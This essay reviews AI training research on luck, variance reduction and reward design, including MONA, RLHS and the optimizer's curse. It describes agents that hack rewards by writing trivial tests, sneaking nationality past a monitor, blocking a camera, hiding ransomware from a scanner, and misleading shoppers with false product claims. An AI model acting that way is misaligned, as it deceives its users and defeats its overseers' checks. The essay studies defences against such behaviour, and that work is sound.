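All of this depends on knowing the odds. Suppose an evaluator of the all-in hand has exact values for every card but believes that the agent wins 85% of the time instead of 75%. The value before the card is then 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 100 = 70. The corrected result is 70 whichever card arrives, so the scores don't vary, but they are all 20 chips too high.

The odds of each card are known exactly, and a poker program can report the probability of each action it might have taken, but those action probabilities are sometimes missing. Kim and Sandholm had the records of the Pluribus match without the program's action probabilities, so they could correct only for the luck of the cards. One set of value estimates reduced the standard error only slightly, from 8.8 big blinds per 100 hands to 8.5. Another set, trained on less data, raised it to 9.9. The original researchers,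 who had the action probabilities, reduced it to 2.5.

This correction is much harder to make in open-ended work. Removing the storm's effect from the result of the failed product launch requires the probability of a storm that week and estimates of the launch's value with and without one. A weather service might supply a decent probability, but nobody has odds for a rival's sudden price cut or a reporter's passing interest in the product, and nobody can list everything else that might have happened instead. The evaluator can still correct only for the storm, just as AIVAT makes no correction for the opponent's choices. The result stays unbiased if the storm's probability is right, but most of the noise remains.

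The odds also have to be right given everything that happened beforehand, including the agent's own action. If an agent chose the launch week because it had seen the forecast, the average storm rate for the season would be the wrong number to use.

### Does less noise mean better training?

Developers control much of the chance in AI training because they build the simulated environments and grading programs. This matters because a single unlucky result can mislead an agent. In *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), the better of two tools failed by chance. Language agents that then read their own written lesson from the failure chose the worse tool in 11.6% of the next runs, compared with 0.4% for agents that read an irrelevant note. Reinforcement learning averages over many results, so luck should mostly slow it down, and removing luck should speed it up. Two 2026 studies of language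 agents tested versions of this idea and found smaller benefits than the drop in noise would suggest.

*Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) uses a group-normalized method, which scores each attempt at a task against its group's average. If a tool breaks down during one attempt but not another, the comparison partly measures luck. Sakib therefore gave all the attempts in a group the same luck with tool faults and grading errors, so that if a database is down for one, it is down for all. This removes differences in the environment's luck between attempts without the value estimates that AIVAT needs.

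Split the variance of the reward into a part that comes from the environment's luck, σ²(env), and the remainder, σ²(pol). The difference between two attempts then has variance

2 × [σ²(env) + σ²(pol)] with separate luck, and 2 × σ²(pol) with shared luck

At the start of training with tool faults, luck accounted for 33% to 38% of the reward variance, so giving the compared attempts the same luck made the comparisons about a third less noisy.

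However, the agent learns from updates to its parameters, which depend on more than the differences in reward. Each attempt has a direction, the change in parameters that would make it more likely, and the update is the sum of these directions weighted by the attempts' scores. Sakib gives an example in which an agent chooses between a right and a wrong action with equal probability, eight times per group, and the grader marks 10% of right answers as wrong. With separate errors, about two-thirds of groups contain no error. In most of the others, the grader marks a single right answer wrong, which usually makes the update somewhat too small. With shared errors, 90% of groups contain no error, but in the other 10% every right answer is marked wrong, so the agent learns nothing from them. The average update is the same in both cases. Sharing errors reduces the variance of the reward differences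 by 9% but makes the variance of the updates 2.2 times as large.

Sharing helps in other groups. When all eight answers are right, the agent has nothing to learn from comparing them, but separate errors create a false difference 57% of the time, and the algorithm then pushes the agent away from a correct answer. Shared errors never create this false difference. Sakib derives an exact condition for this kind of grading error: sharing makes the updates less noisy if the average squared size of an error-free update is smaller than a measure of how much the successful attempts differ in direction. The condition fails in the two-action example, where the first quantity is 0.050 and the second is 0.014.

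It held in the real experiment, where Sakib trained a 2-billion-parameter model to handle customer requests in a simulated back office, with 13 tools and eight attempts per task. In one condition, a quarter of the eligible tool calls went wrong, and in the other, the grader rejected 10% of correct results. Sharing reduced the variance of the updates by 40% to 63% for tool faults and by 21% to 30% for grading errors.

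The gains in learning were less clear. Before most of the runs, Sakib had set the criterion that shared luck must raise the success rate, averaged over training, by at least 3 percentage points, and must raise it in each of three pairs of runs. Neither condition met this criterion. With tool faults the average gain was 3.7 points, but one pair did slightly worse with shared luck. With grading errors the gain was 0.3 points, with a margin of error from about −3 to +3. The agents trained with shared tool faults did finish with a success rate of 66.8%, compared with 61.8% for the others, and were ahead in all three pairs, which is encouraging but rests on very few runs. A drawback of sharing was that in more than half of the groups with shared faults, every attempt got the same reward, so the algorithm had nothing to compare. This happened in about 13% of groups with separate faults.

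The second study removed noise that comes from the agent's wording rather than from luck in the world. A language agent usually writes some reasoning before it names an action, and the environment carries out only the action. Standard training adjusts the probability of every word, so two attempts that choose the same action for the same reward can produce different updates because the agent phrased its reasoning differently. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *RLiD* that this wording noise averages zero if the reward depends only on the action, so removing it leaves the expected update unchanged. In a small game about crossing a slippery frozen lake, wording accounted for 71% of the variance in the update directions (before any weighting by reward) when the agent wrote only an answer, and 97% when it first wrote up to 30 words of reasoning.

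RLiD avoids the problem by having the model choose from a menu of actions instead of writing. On a benchmark of household tasks, a training process that began this way reached 99.3% success with 12.7 hours of computing on a high-end chip, while ordinary training of the same model took 17.3 hours to reach 86.6%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the noise, because RLiD also changes how much computing each attempt takes and makes invalid actions impossible. So Chen and colleagues ran a separate test on a model whose reasoning was short enough that they could calculate the wording noise exactly and remove it while changing nothing else.

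The updates pointed in a better direction in all six settings, but a single update brought no detectable extra improvement in the agent's success. Across 40 pairs of longer training runs, Chen and colleagues found a gain of about 7% by their measure of progress. They then set a criterion of at least a 10% gain before testing eight new sets of runs. The gain was 1.3%, too small to distinguish from zero. They conclude that the reduction in noise does not explain RLiD's benchmark results.

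Part of the explanation may be that training already averages over many attempts. Each of Sakib's updates combined 192, so much of the noise in any one group canceled before it reached the model. Another part is that wording was not the main obstacle. On the frozen lake, Chen and colleagues could calculate the exact expected value of every move, which is what a perfect overseer would report. A single update using those values raised the agent's chance of success by 0.99 percentage points, compared with 0.57 for an update of the same size using scores from observed results. Observed results gave no credit to about 46% of moves, because every attempt in the group had succeeded or every one had failed. In separate runs of thirty updates, agents trained on exact values finished with a success rate of 30% to 32%, compared with 29% to 30% for those trained on observed results. That difference could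 be luck, since there were only four sets of runs with exact values and eight with observed results.

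## MONA, an AI training method that rewards expected usefulness

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, leaves later outcomes out of the reward, whereas the poker researchers keep the realized outcome and subtract some of the luck. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA at Google DeepMind. They leave out later outcomes because they worry that an agent trained on outcomes will learn plans that score well but are bad in ways no human would notice, not because outcomes are noisy.

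### From approval-directed agents to MONA

The idea goes back to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, it would play the moves that the overseer considers good, even if other moves were better. Its decisions are therefore only as good as the agent's or the overseer's judgment, whichever is worse. Christiano thought this limitation was often acceptable because mistakes would be milder. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent acts carelessly, but an agent whose developer specified the wrong goal may have a reason to hide the problem.

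Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) turned the proposal into training algorithms in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. They wanted to address agents that interfere with their own feedback, for instance by pressing a button that adds points to their score. At each step, their agent draws two actions independently from its policy (its current rule for choosing actions), carries out one, and asks the overseer to rate the other. If the agent presses the button and this adds 10 points to the rating, the points go to the action it asked about, which was drawn independently of the one it carried out. Over many steps, every action benefits equally, so the extra points cancel out.

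Uesato and colleagues trained agents to maximize their next rating and ignore all later ones, because each rating already takes an action's long-term consequences into account. In a simulated 3D world, agents trained in the standard way tampered with their feedback, while these agents did not. The proof covers only tampering that shifts all ratings by the same amount, and it assumes that the overseer judges long-term consequences accurately. Research on MONA uses the same kind of short-sighted training but examines what happens when the overseer is imperfect.

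### The two objectives

Suppose an agent is in state sᵢ at step i of a task and has to choose an action a. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to maximize

r(sᵢ, a) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + ...]

where r is the reward for a single step and E stands for the average over everything that might happen next. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. MONA trains the agent to maximize

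rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward for the step, and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. Both objectives take the future into account. Farquhar and colleagues call the ordinary approach "foresight-via-optimization", because the agent learns through training which early actions lead to high rewards later. In MONA's "foresight-via-reward", the agent gets credit for an action's later benefits only if the overseer expected them.

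Farquhar and colleagues prove that the MONA agent behaves optimally if the overseer's reward, rᴬ, equals the later reward that an optimal agent would collect on average. The immediate reward and rᴬ then add up to the action's expected value, Q(a), with luck averaged out.

They also prove that, even with an imperfect overseer, a MONA agent that maximizes this objective does at least as well as a human expert if rᴬ is the average of what that expert would collect by taking over after the action. An agent that only imitated the expert would repeat the expert's mistakes, but a MONA agent can do better than the expert because at every step it takes the action with the best prospects, even where the expert would have done something else.

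### Why the overseer must not see what happens

One reason to keep outcomes from the overseer is the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found in judgments of the bypass operation. Farquhar and colleagues have a different reason, which would apply even to an overseer without that bias.

They imagine a developer training an agent to earn money with a computer. The agent discovers that it can profit by emailing people ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The developer hasn't foreseen this, but does scan outgoing messages for malicious code and penalizes the agent when the scanner finds some. Under ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because doing so leads to more money. A MONA agent has no such reason to compress the code, because compressing it doesn't look any more useful to the overseer than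 leaving it alone, and so earns no extra approval. This is true even if the overseer has never thought about compression. But if the overseer waited to see how much money came in before rating each step, the agent would again have a reason to compress the code.

Farquhar and colleagues make the argument precise with a causal diagram. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can change its reward by affecting that thing. Ordinary training gives the agent an incentive to control every later state and reward, while MONA limits this incentive to the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. A MONA agent still has an incentive to make its current action look better than it is, but not to prepare a trick that would increase its reward later.

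How strict the rule has to be depends on the size of a step. In the discussion of the MONA blog post, one of its authors recommends letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. This would prevent many silly errors and, in the author's view, should be safe. Each step must be small enough that the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it.

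### Three tests

Farquhar and colleagues define multi-step reward hacking as a strategy that earns a high reward through at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. They built three environments in which this kind of hacking was easy to do and detect.

In the first experiment, an agent based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes a program to solve it. Another copy of the model checks that the tests are valid and correct, but not that they cover the whole problem. The program's score is the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length. Because Gemini could already solve such problems, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve its performance.

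After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only whether the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 came back as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. It then wrote a program that returned any list unchanged. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Over ten training runs with each method, MONA agents had lower measured scores on average but did better on the withheld tests.

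In the second environment, a Gemini agent summarizes an invented loan application, then decides from the summary alone whether to accept the application. A monitor penalizes any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the best average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

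With ordinary training, the agent passed the forbidden attribute through the summary and scored well above 0.4. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on an application. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step it takes. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The researchers want the agent to push in one box, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both. Agents learned to block the camera under ordinary training but not under MONA. Even when MONA training started with an agent that always blocked the camera, the agent stopped doing so and learned to push in a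 single box.

In the programming and loan tasks, the ordinary agent and the MONA agent received exactly the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training credited the first step with the second step's score. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of that credit, and the experiments show that removing it can stop a multi-step hack. They are weaker evidence about how well an overseer's expectations can replace outcomes in general, because the MONA agents still learned from the program's test results and the loan's correct answer, which are realized outcomes that arrive after the agent acts.

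MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit within one step. In some runs of the programming task, the agent wrote a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. The length penalty removed the incentive to do this, but MONA itself did not discourage it. An agent trained with MONA might also still carry out a multi-step hack, for example because the first move happens to look best to the overseer, or because the agent has picked up goals that its rewards do not directly encourage.

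### Errors that never average out

Farquhar and colleagues also used Camera Dropbox for their closest study of an unreliable overseer. They first computed the best policy for an "ideal" reward, which gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for the second. They then calculated the value of each position under this policy and used these values as perfect approval. To simulate a worse overseer, they added random errors drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε.

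The researchers also varied the agent's horizon, the number of steps over which training counts real rewards. A horizon of one is MONA, and a horizon as long as the episode is ordinary reinforcement learning. With perfect approval, the MONA agent behaved as intended. As errors in the approval grew, the MONA agent failed more often, and agents needed a longer horizon to do well. But a longer horizon made camera-blocking more likely. Even with large errors, they found a horizon at which the agent performed well without hacking.

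This may be evidence that MONA tolerates a noisy overseer, depending on whether the overseer makes a new error each time the agent reaches a position (variance) or repeats the same error (bias).

The errors are almost certainly fixed rather than redrawn for each rating. Farquhar and colleagues write that they added noise to the value function and used "the result" as the approval function, which describes a table calculated once. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), which repackages and extends their released code, describes the original approval as "a single exact tensor", meaning a fixed table of numbers. For a horizon of one, whether the errors are fixed makes no difference, because the algorithm updates its values only once before it settles on a policy and so cannot average several ratings of the same position.

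The size of the errors matters because good and bad moves on the grid are often close in value. Each step carries a penalty of 0.01, so a move toward the goal is worth only 0.02 more than a move away from it. The noisiest approval that Farquhar and colleagues discuss has ε = 0.9. If every position has its own error, the difference between two errors has a standard deviation of 0.9 × √2, or about 1.27. The overseer therefore ranks the two moves correctly only 50.6% of the time. It prefers even a blunder that loses a full point to the good move 22% of the time.

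If the overseer made a new error with each rating, about 2,800 ratings of each move would raise the 50.6% to 80%. With fixed errors, the agent could even move back and forth between two overrated positions until its 50 steps ran out.

So the experiment tests bias, which makes the result more impressive than it would have been for variance. However, this kind of bias is harmless because the errors are independent of one another and favor no particular strategy. A human overseer's errors would probably follow a pattern, such as favoring actions that come with a confident explanation, and an agent could learn to exploit it. An experiment with bell-curve errors scattered over a grid can't show how MONA would perform in that case.

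MONA also did not overcome the large errors by itself. Overcoming them required a longer horizon, which lets the agent count real rewards several steps ahead and rely less on the overseer. When Farquhar and colleagues removed the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all, but it avoided hacking better than it did with very noisy approval. Presumably some of the random errors had made positions with a blocked camera look attractive.

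The longest safe horizon depends on how many steps the hack takes. In a version of the grid with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. Developers wouldn't normally know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative guess.

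None of these experiments varied intrinsic unpredictability. Farquhar and colleagues changed the horizon, the errors in the approval, the size of the grid and the difficulty of the hack. On the grid, the only chance event they describe is the choice of starting position. The loan data do contain something like luck, because the researchers reversed a random 30% of the answers implied by cash flow, and an agent that ignores nationality can't tell which ones. The MONA agent still learned the sensible rule, but the share of reversed answers stayed at 30% throughout.

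A direct test would use a grid where moves sometimes fail at random, and compare how much extra training each kind of reward needs as failures become more common. Neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Heath ran this test.

### Six ways to construct approval

Approval can come from a quick guess or months of research, and how much it depends on real events varies widely. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The table also shows whether luck affects the reward, which depends on whether anyone plays out the rest of the task.

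| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Does luck enter the reward? | Does the incentive for multi-step hacking return? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after the action | No | No |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | No | No |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | No | Yes, if the predictor foresees a high score and does not report that it comes from a hack |
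| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting reward | Yes | Partly: the agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Yes, but only the simulator's luck | Yes, except for hacks that depend on things missing from the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality and calculates the reward as ordinary training would | Yes | Yes, in full |

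In the safest and most restrictive construction, the overseer imagines finishing the task personally, and so approves only of actions they could follow up. In pinball, an overseer who can't catch the ball on a flipper would rate a shot up the ramp poorly, even if the agent catches the ball every time. Predicting what the agent will do with the ball avoids this problem. Farquhar and colleagues expect this construction to be the right one in many cases, and count the first-step rewards in their own experiments as examples of it.

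A prediction market keeps luck out of the reward, because traders set the price before anyone knows the outcome, but it can still reward hacking. Suppose the overseer of the loan task asks a market how well the agent will score. Traders are paid for predicting the score correctly, so those who notice that the summary gives away the applicant's nationality will predict a high score. The overseer then approves of the summary without learning why the price is high.

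Removing luck from a reward does not help if the reward measures the wrong thing. An overseer with a simulator could remove almost all of the luck by running the simulation a thousand times and averaging the results. In the loan task, this average would be close to 1 for an agent that makes full use of nationality and 0.4 for one that makes the best use of cash flow. The average would precisely estimate the wrong quantity, and the agent would learn the hack faster because the reward would be less noisy. In the model R = Q(a) + e, removing e leaves Q(a), which is the expected value of whatever the reward measures.

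Judging by expected value therefore protects an agent's training from luck, but not from a badly chosen reward. MONA guards against reward hacking by requiring that a person be able to see why an action is good before it is approved.

### When hacking came back

Farquhar and colleagues tested one of the riskier ways to construct approval on the loan task. After the agent wrote its summary, a separate model that did not learn during training made the loan decision. The agent received the score of that decision as approval for its summary. This looks safe at first, because the agent is still myopic and a different model makes the decision, so the agent can't coordinate with its future self.

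The agent quickly learned to pass nationality to the other model through the summary. When the researchers changed the nationality on an application, the decisions changed too. This did not happen when the agent was trained with approval from a language model that rated the summary without seeing any decision. Using a fixed model for the decisions had removed the agent's incentive to cooperate with itself, but not its incentive to exploit how that model makes decisions.

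A further analysis suggests that ordinary training goes through both stages. Early on, the ordinary agent's summaries worked about as well with a fixed decision-maker as with the agent itself making the decision, so its hack required little coordination. Later, it learned a better hack that relied on making the decision itself.

### What a learned overseer costs

The perfect approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already encoded the right answer, and no real overseer has such a policy. In March 2026, Heath published a first attempt to replace this approval with approval that a model learns from examples.

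Heath first took the original results from the data released with the MONA code. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With perfect approval, the MONA agent hacked in 0.0% and did the task as intended in 99.9%. Heath did not retrain the agents, so these figures confirm what Farquhar and colleagues recorded but are not an independent replication. Heath did rerun the simpler version of the experiment, which calculates the agent's policy from a table.

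For the learned overseer, Heath trained two simple statistical models on example positions and moves. One estimates the probability that a move belongs to intended behavior, and the other estimates the probability that it belongs to a hack. The overseer's approval is the first probability minus the second. The best agent trained this way had these results.

| Agent | Hacked | Did the task as intended |
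|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Task success was therefore 88 percentage points lower with learned approval. Heath attributes much of this gap to insufficient training. The best agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. A fairer comparison would train an agent with perfect approval for the same 1,536 steps, which would separate the effect of a worse overseer from that of shorter training.

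The zero in the hacking column is just as hard to interpret. Blocking the camera and then pushing in two boxes takes more skill than pushing in one, and an agent that can rarely push in one box is unlikely to do this. Heath acknowledges this and notes that most of the results come from a single run. With more training, the agent might learn to do the task or to hack.

The learned overseer also needs somebody to label examples of hacking before it can learn to recognize them, whereas MONA is supposed to work without such labels. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for cases in which nobody can tell that a hack is taking place. A learned overseer for those cases would have to predict usefulness from examples in which some hacks are labeled "good".

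### Move 37

In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who saw only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer rating the move before seeing the result would have scored it low, and an agent trained on such scores would have learned not to play it. If the overseer has to foresee why an action is good, the agent may never discover good actions that the overseer couldn't have recognized.

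Farquhar and colleagues accept that Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, and describe the loss as a deliberate trade. They argue that Go is a special case because its reward is perfectly specified, so a baffling strategy that keeps winning must be a good one. When the reward might be wrong, a baffling strategy with a high score could be either a discovery or a hack, and the overseer may not be able to tell which, so MONA gives up both.

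They also argue that the loss is smaller than it seems. People can often recognize a good plan they could not have devised, and a MONA agent can carry out familiar plans at a speed and scale no human could match. They proposed MONA for much more capable systems, whose plans humans might not be able to check. They did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, whose hacks they thought developers could still detect and correct.

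The reply is convincing where measurements are poor, but it doesn't estimate how many good strategies an overseer would miss. In the programming task, MONA produced the better agent as well as the safer one, because the measured score was so easy to cheat. A task with an accurate score and a surprising best strategy would have shown how much performance is lost when the overseer misses good strategies, but none of the three environments had both.

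Experts misjudged Move 37 because they did not understand the position well enough, not because of luck, since Go has no dice or hidden cards. In the earlier model's terms, the move had a large negative b. AlphaGo could learn to play such moves because it could play an enormous number of games against itself and count the wins, whereas a company considering a merger can't try it many times and count the successes.

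An agent might get some of these moves approved by explaining them. Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to argue for an action before the overseer rates it, and a strong Go player might have accepted Move 37 after seeing the likely continuations. But the agent could also argue for bad moves, and the overseer would be rating the argument as well as the move. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

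## Hindsight feedback, and agents that raise the overseer's expectations

An agent that explains its actions can earn more approval by finding better actions, or by making the overseer expect more from the ones it already has. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied the second possibility in AI shopping assistants. Its remedy is to have raters judge a conversation only after seeing a simulation of what happens next. This is nearly the opposite of MONA, which keeps the overseer from seeing consequences.

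### The wrong television

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, people rate the assistant's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Raters usually judge an answer immediately. For example, a customer who has just chosen a television with the assistant's help doesn't yet know how good it is, so the rating depends on what the customer expects, and much of that expectation comes from what the assistant said.

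Liang and colleagues distinguish the foresight value, which is the benefit the customer expects after the conversation, from the hindsight value, which is the expected benefit according to a world model that simulates what happens next. The assistant can change the customer's beliefs, but it can't change the world model's predictions if the world model receives no record of the conversation.

They tested the idea on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In each task, a customer needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and can pick one of three options or none. The assistant sees every option's features, but the customer has to ask about them. Picking an option without the needed feature has a utility of −1, and picking nothing has a utility of 0. For a suitable option, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

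The assistants were two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated both the customer and the outcomes. To check the simulation, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people to judge each of ten shopping scenarios. In all ten, the majority preferred the same store as the model, and the model's purchases matched people's 95% of the time.

Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. Llama-2-7B finished with an average satisfaction of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average utility of −0.71. For utility to be that low, at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed. In one conversation, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight feedback, the assistant admitted that none of the options had 8K resolution. Average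 satisfaction was lower with hindsight feedback, at 0.41, but average utility was higher, at 0.18.

These figures come from PPO, an algorithm that keeps generating new answers and scoring them during training. With DPO, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons, immediate feedback did less damage, with utility at −0.51. An assistant that can try out new answers probably has more chances to discover which exaggerations work.

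Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with a version of Llama-3-8B trained on one of the two kinds of feedback. Participants rated the assistant after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement and could return it. Afterward, everyone rated the assistant again.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
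| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have no reason to prefer the better assistant. The participants were shopping for assigned features in ten invented scenarios and did not spend their own money, but the gap in regret is large.

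Ordinary use also provides some evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for ones that might leave users with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't reflect their own values. Severe cases were rare. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Some users sent messages the assistant had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The ratings don't prove that the assistant had inflated anyone's expectations, and Sharma and colleagues note that some people may simply want to defer to it.

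### More raters make it worse

Suppose no television in the store has 8K resolution. If the assistant admits this, the customer buys nothing, which has a value of 0, and gives a rating of 0. If the assistant claims that one does, the customer buys it. The purchase has a value of −1, but the customer expects a value of 1 and rates the conversation accordingly.

In the earlier model, J = Q + b + n, the honest answer has Q = 0 and b = 0, while the false one has Q = −1 and b = 2. The false answer's true value is lower by 1, but its bias is higher by 2, so it gets the higher rating.

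If each rating also has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and one person rates each answer, the honest answer gets the higher score 24% of the time, by luck. If 25 people rate each answer and the developer compares the averages, the honest answer scores higher about once in 5,000 comparisons, because averaging removes most of the random error that sometimes hid the bias.

More episodes don't help either. Bad luck would average out over a thousand customers, but this error doesn't, because every customer hears the same false claim from the assistant and forms the same false expectation. The assistant also has a reason to make the error larger, since raising b by 1 earns as much as raising Q by 1, and it is usually easier to describe a television as better than to find a better one.

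Hindsight feedback breaks this link. The customer who bought the television learns that it isn't 8K and gives a rating of −1, so the honest answer scores higher. The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the small assistant's own model, utility under PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

### What the customer still doesn't see

In most of the experiments, customers learned only about the product they had bought. In one example, a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Of the three models, the $950 and $770 ones have them, and the list does not specify whether the $584 one does. An assistant trained on immediate feedback recommended the $584 model. An assistant trained on hindsight feedback mentioned only the $950 model, and the customer bought it.

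The customer got adjustable racks and had no reason to complain, because nothing revealed that a cheaper model would have been good enough. The purchase scores 770/950, or about 0.81, on the experiment's measure, so the omission lowered the score by 0.19, far less than buying an unsuitable machine would have. But it shows a limit of judging by outcomes, because the customer learns how only one choice turned out and still has to form a belief about the others, and the assistant can influence that belief. Liang and colleagues also tested "oracle" hindsight, which gives customers the full information.

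Showing raters the outcome can also let luck back into their ratings. If 5% of a good brand's televisions arrive broken, some customers will give low ratings to good advice to buy that brand. Simulating many outcomes averages this out. In the shopping tasks, however, the main outcome was whether the product had a certain feature, which doesn't depend on chance. The experiments therefore test whether hindsight protects raters from being misled, but not how well it handles outcomes that are inherently unpredictable.

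The simulation also has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove that if it covers N steps after the conversation, the missing future can change the comparison between two assistants by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount per step. If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, this limit is about 6.3 after ten steps and 0.09 after fifty. A short simulation is therefore enough only if later consequences count for much less than early ones.

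### Misleading the overseer or tampering with the results

In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues classify the flattery that RLHS targets as single-step reward hacking, which MONA doesn't prevent. But they object that hindsight feedback brings back multi-step reward hacking, citing their loan experiment, in which the hack returned once approval depended on a fixed model's decisions.

For example, suppose the shopping assistant can also edit the store's product database, and raters check this database to see whether a television met the customer's needs. The assistant first marks every television as 8K, then recommends the cheapest. The customer reads that the television is 8K and gives a high rating. If training credits the edit with that rating, the assistant learns to falsify the database. Under MONA, an overseer would judge the edit on its own, before any sale, and would have no reason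 to approve it. A simulator with its own fixed copy of the product data would also prevent this trick, but it would not prevent one that works inside the simulation.

Farquhar and colleagues think single-step hacks are the lesser danger, because a single action gives an agent fewer ways to undermine its evaluation. They also expect such hacks to produce mostly useless behavior. A commenter on their blog post asked whether training would produce actions that look good to the judges but accomplish nothing. Rohin Shah, a developer of MONA, replied with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu, but could then approve going back and clicking on the booking link, so the agent would be inefficient but not useless.

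That reply works for careless mistakes, which the next step can correct. It is weaker against an agent that has learned to mislead, because the overseer may still believe the false claim at the next step, and a customer who has paid for the television may not get another step.

The better choice depends on whether the agent can more easily distort the overseer's expectations or the record of results. A customer buying a television would find it hard to check the claims made about it, but the result is hard to fake, so hindsight feedback is attractive. An agent that manages a company's servers for a month may control the logs that show how well it did, which favors judging each step in advance. A direct comparison would need a task in which the agent can distort both expectations and results. In the shopping tasks it can only mislead the rater, and in Camera Dropbox it can only tamper with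 the outcome.

Sometimes the overseer can avoid the choice by getting better information in advance, though this doesn't help when the relevant facts don't exist yet. The false claim about 8K resolution worked because the rater was playing a customer who couldn't see the list of features. A separate overseer with the list could reject the claim before anyone bought anything. This is closer to what Farquhar and colleagues recommend. They would keep feedback based on foresight and deal with single-step hacks by improving oversight.

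### The optimizer's curse

Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant can't influence the simulator's mistakes, because they don't depend on what the assistant tells the customer. But an agent that can't change a judge's errors can still benefit from them by choosing actions the judge overrates. If the simulator wrongly treats one brand of television as 8K, the assistant can learn to recommend that brand.

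This happens even when the errors are purely random. Suppose an overseer rates ten actions that are all worth 0, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each rating is correct on average, but the action with the highest rating is the one with the largest error. The largest of ten such errors averages about 1.54, so the overseer overestimates the chosen action's value by that much on average.

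*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. The effect grows with the number of options, from 0.85 for three to 1.77 for sixteen and about 3.2 for a thousand. It grows much faster if the errors are heavy-tailed, as they may be in estimates of the damage from a pandemic.

In the example with ten equal actions, the overseer is disappointed but loses nothing by the choice. Choosing the highest estimate is also sensible when the actions differ, as long as they are equally hard to judge. Suppose the true values of the ten actions vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the same as the errors. The highest estimate then averages 2.18, and the true value of the chosen action averages 1.09. Half of that estimate is error, but the overseer still gains an average of 1.09 over choosing at random. Gelman (2026) makes the same point in *The optimizer's curse*, that the curse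 lies in the inflated estimate and not in a bad decision.

The inflation shrinks as the true values move apart, because the choice then depends more on those values and less on errors in the estimates. Smith and Winkler (2007) calculated this for three actions, in a correction to their earlier simulation. When the true values are 1 apart, the overseer picks the best action 73% of the time and overrates the chosen one by an average of 0.54. When they are 3 apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07.

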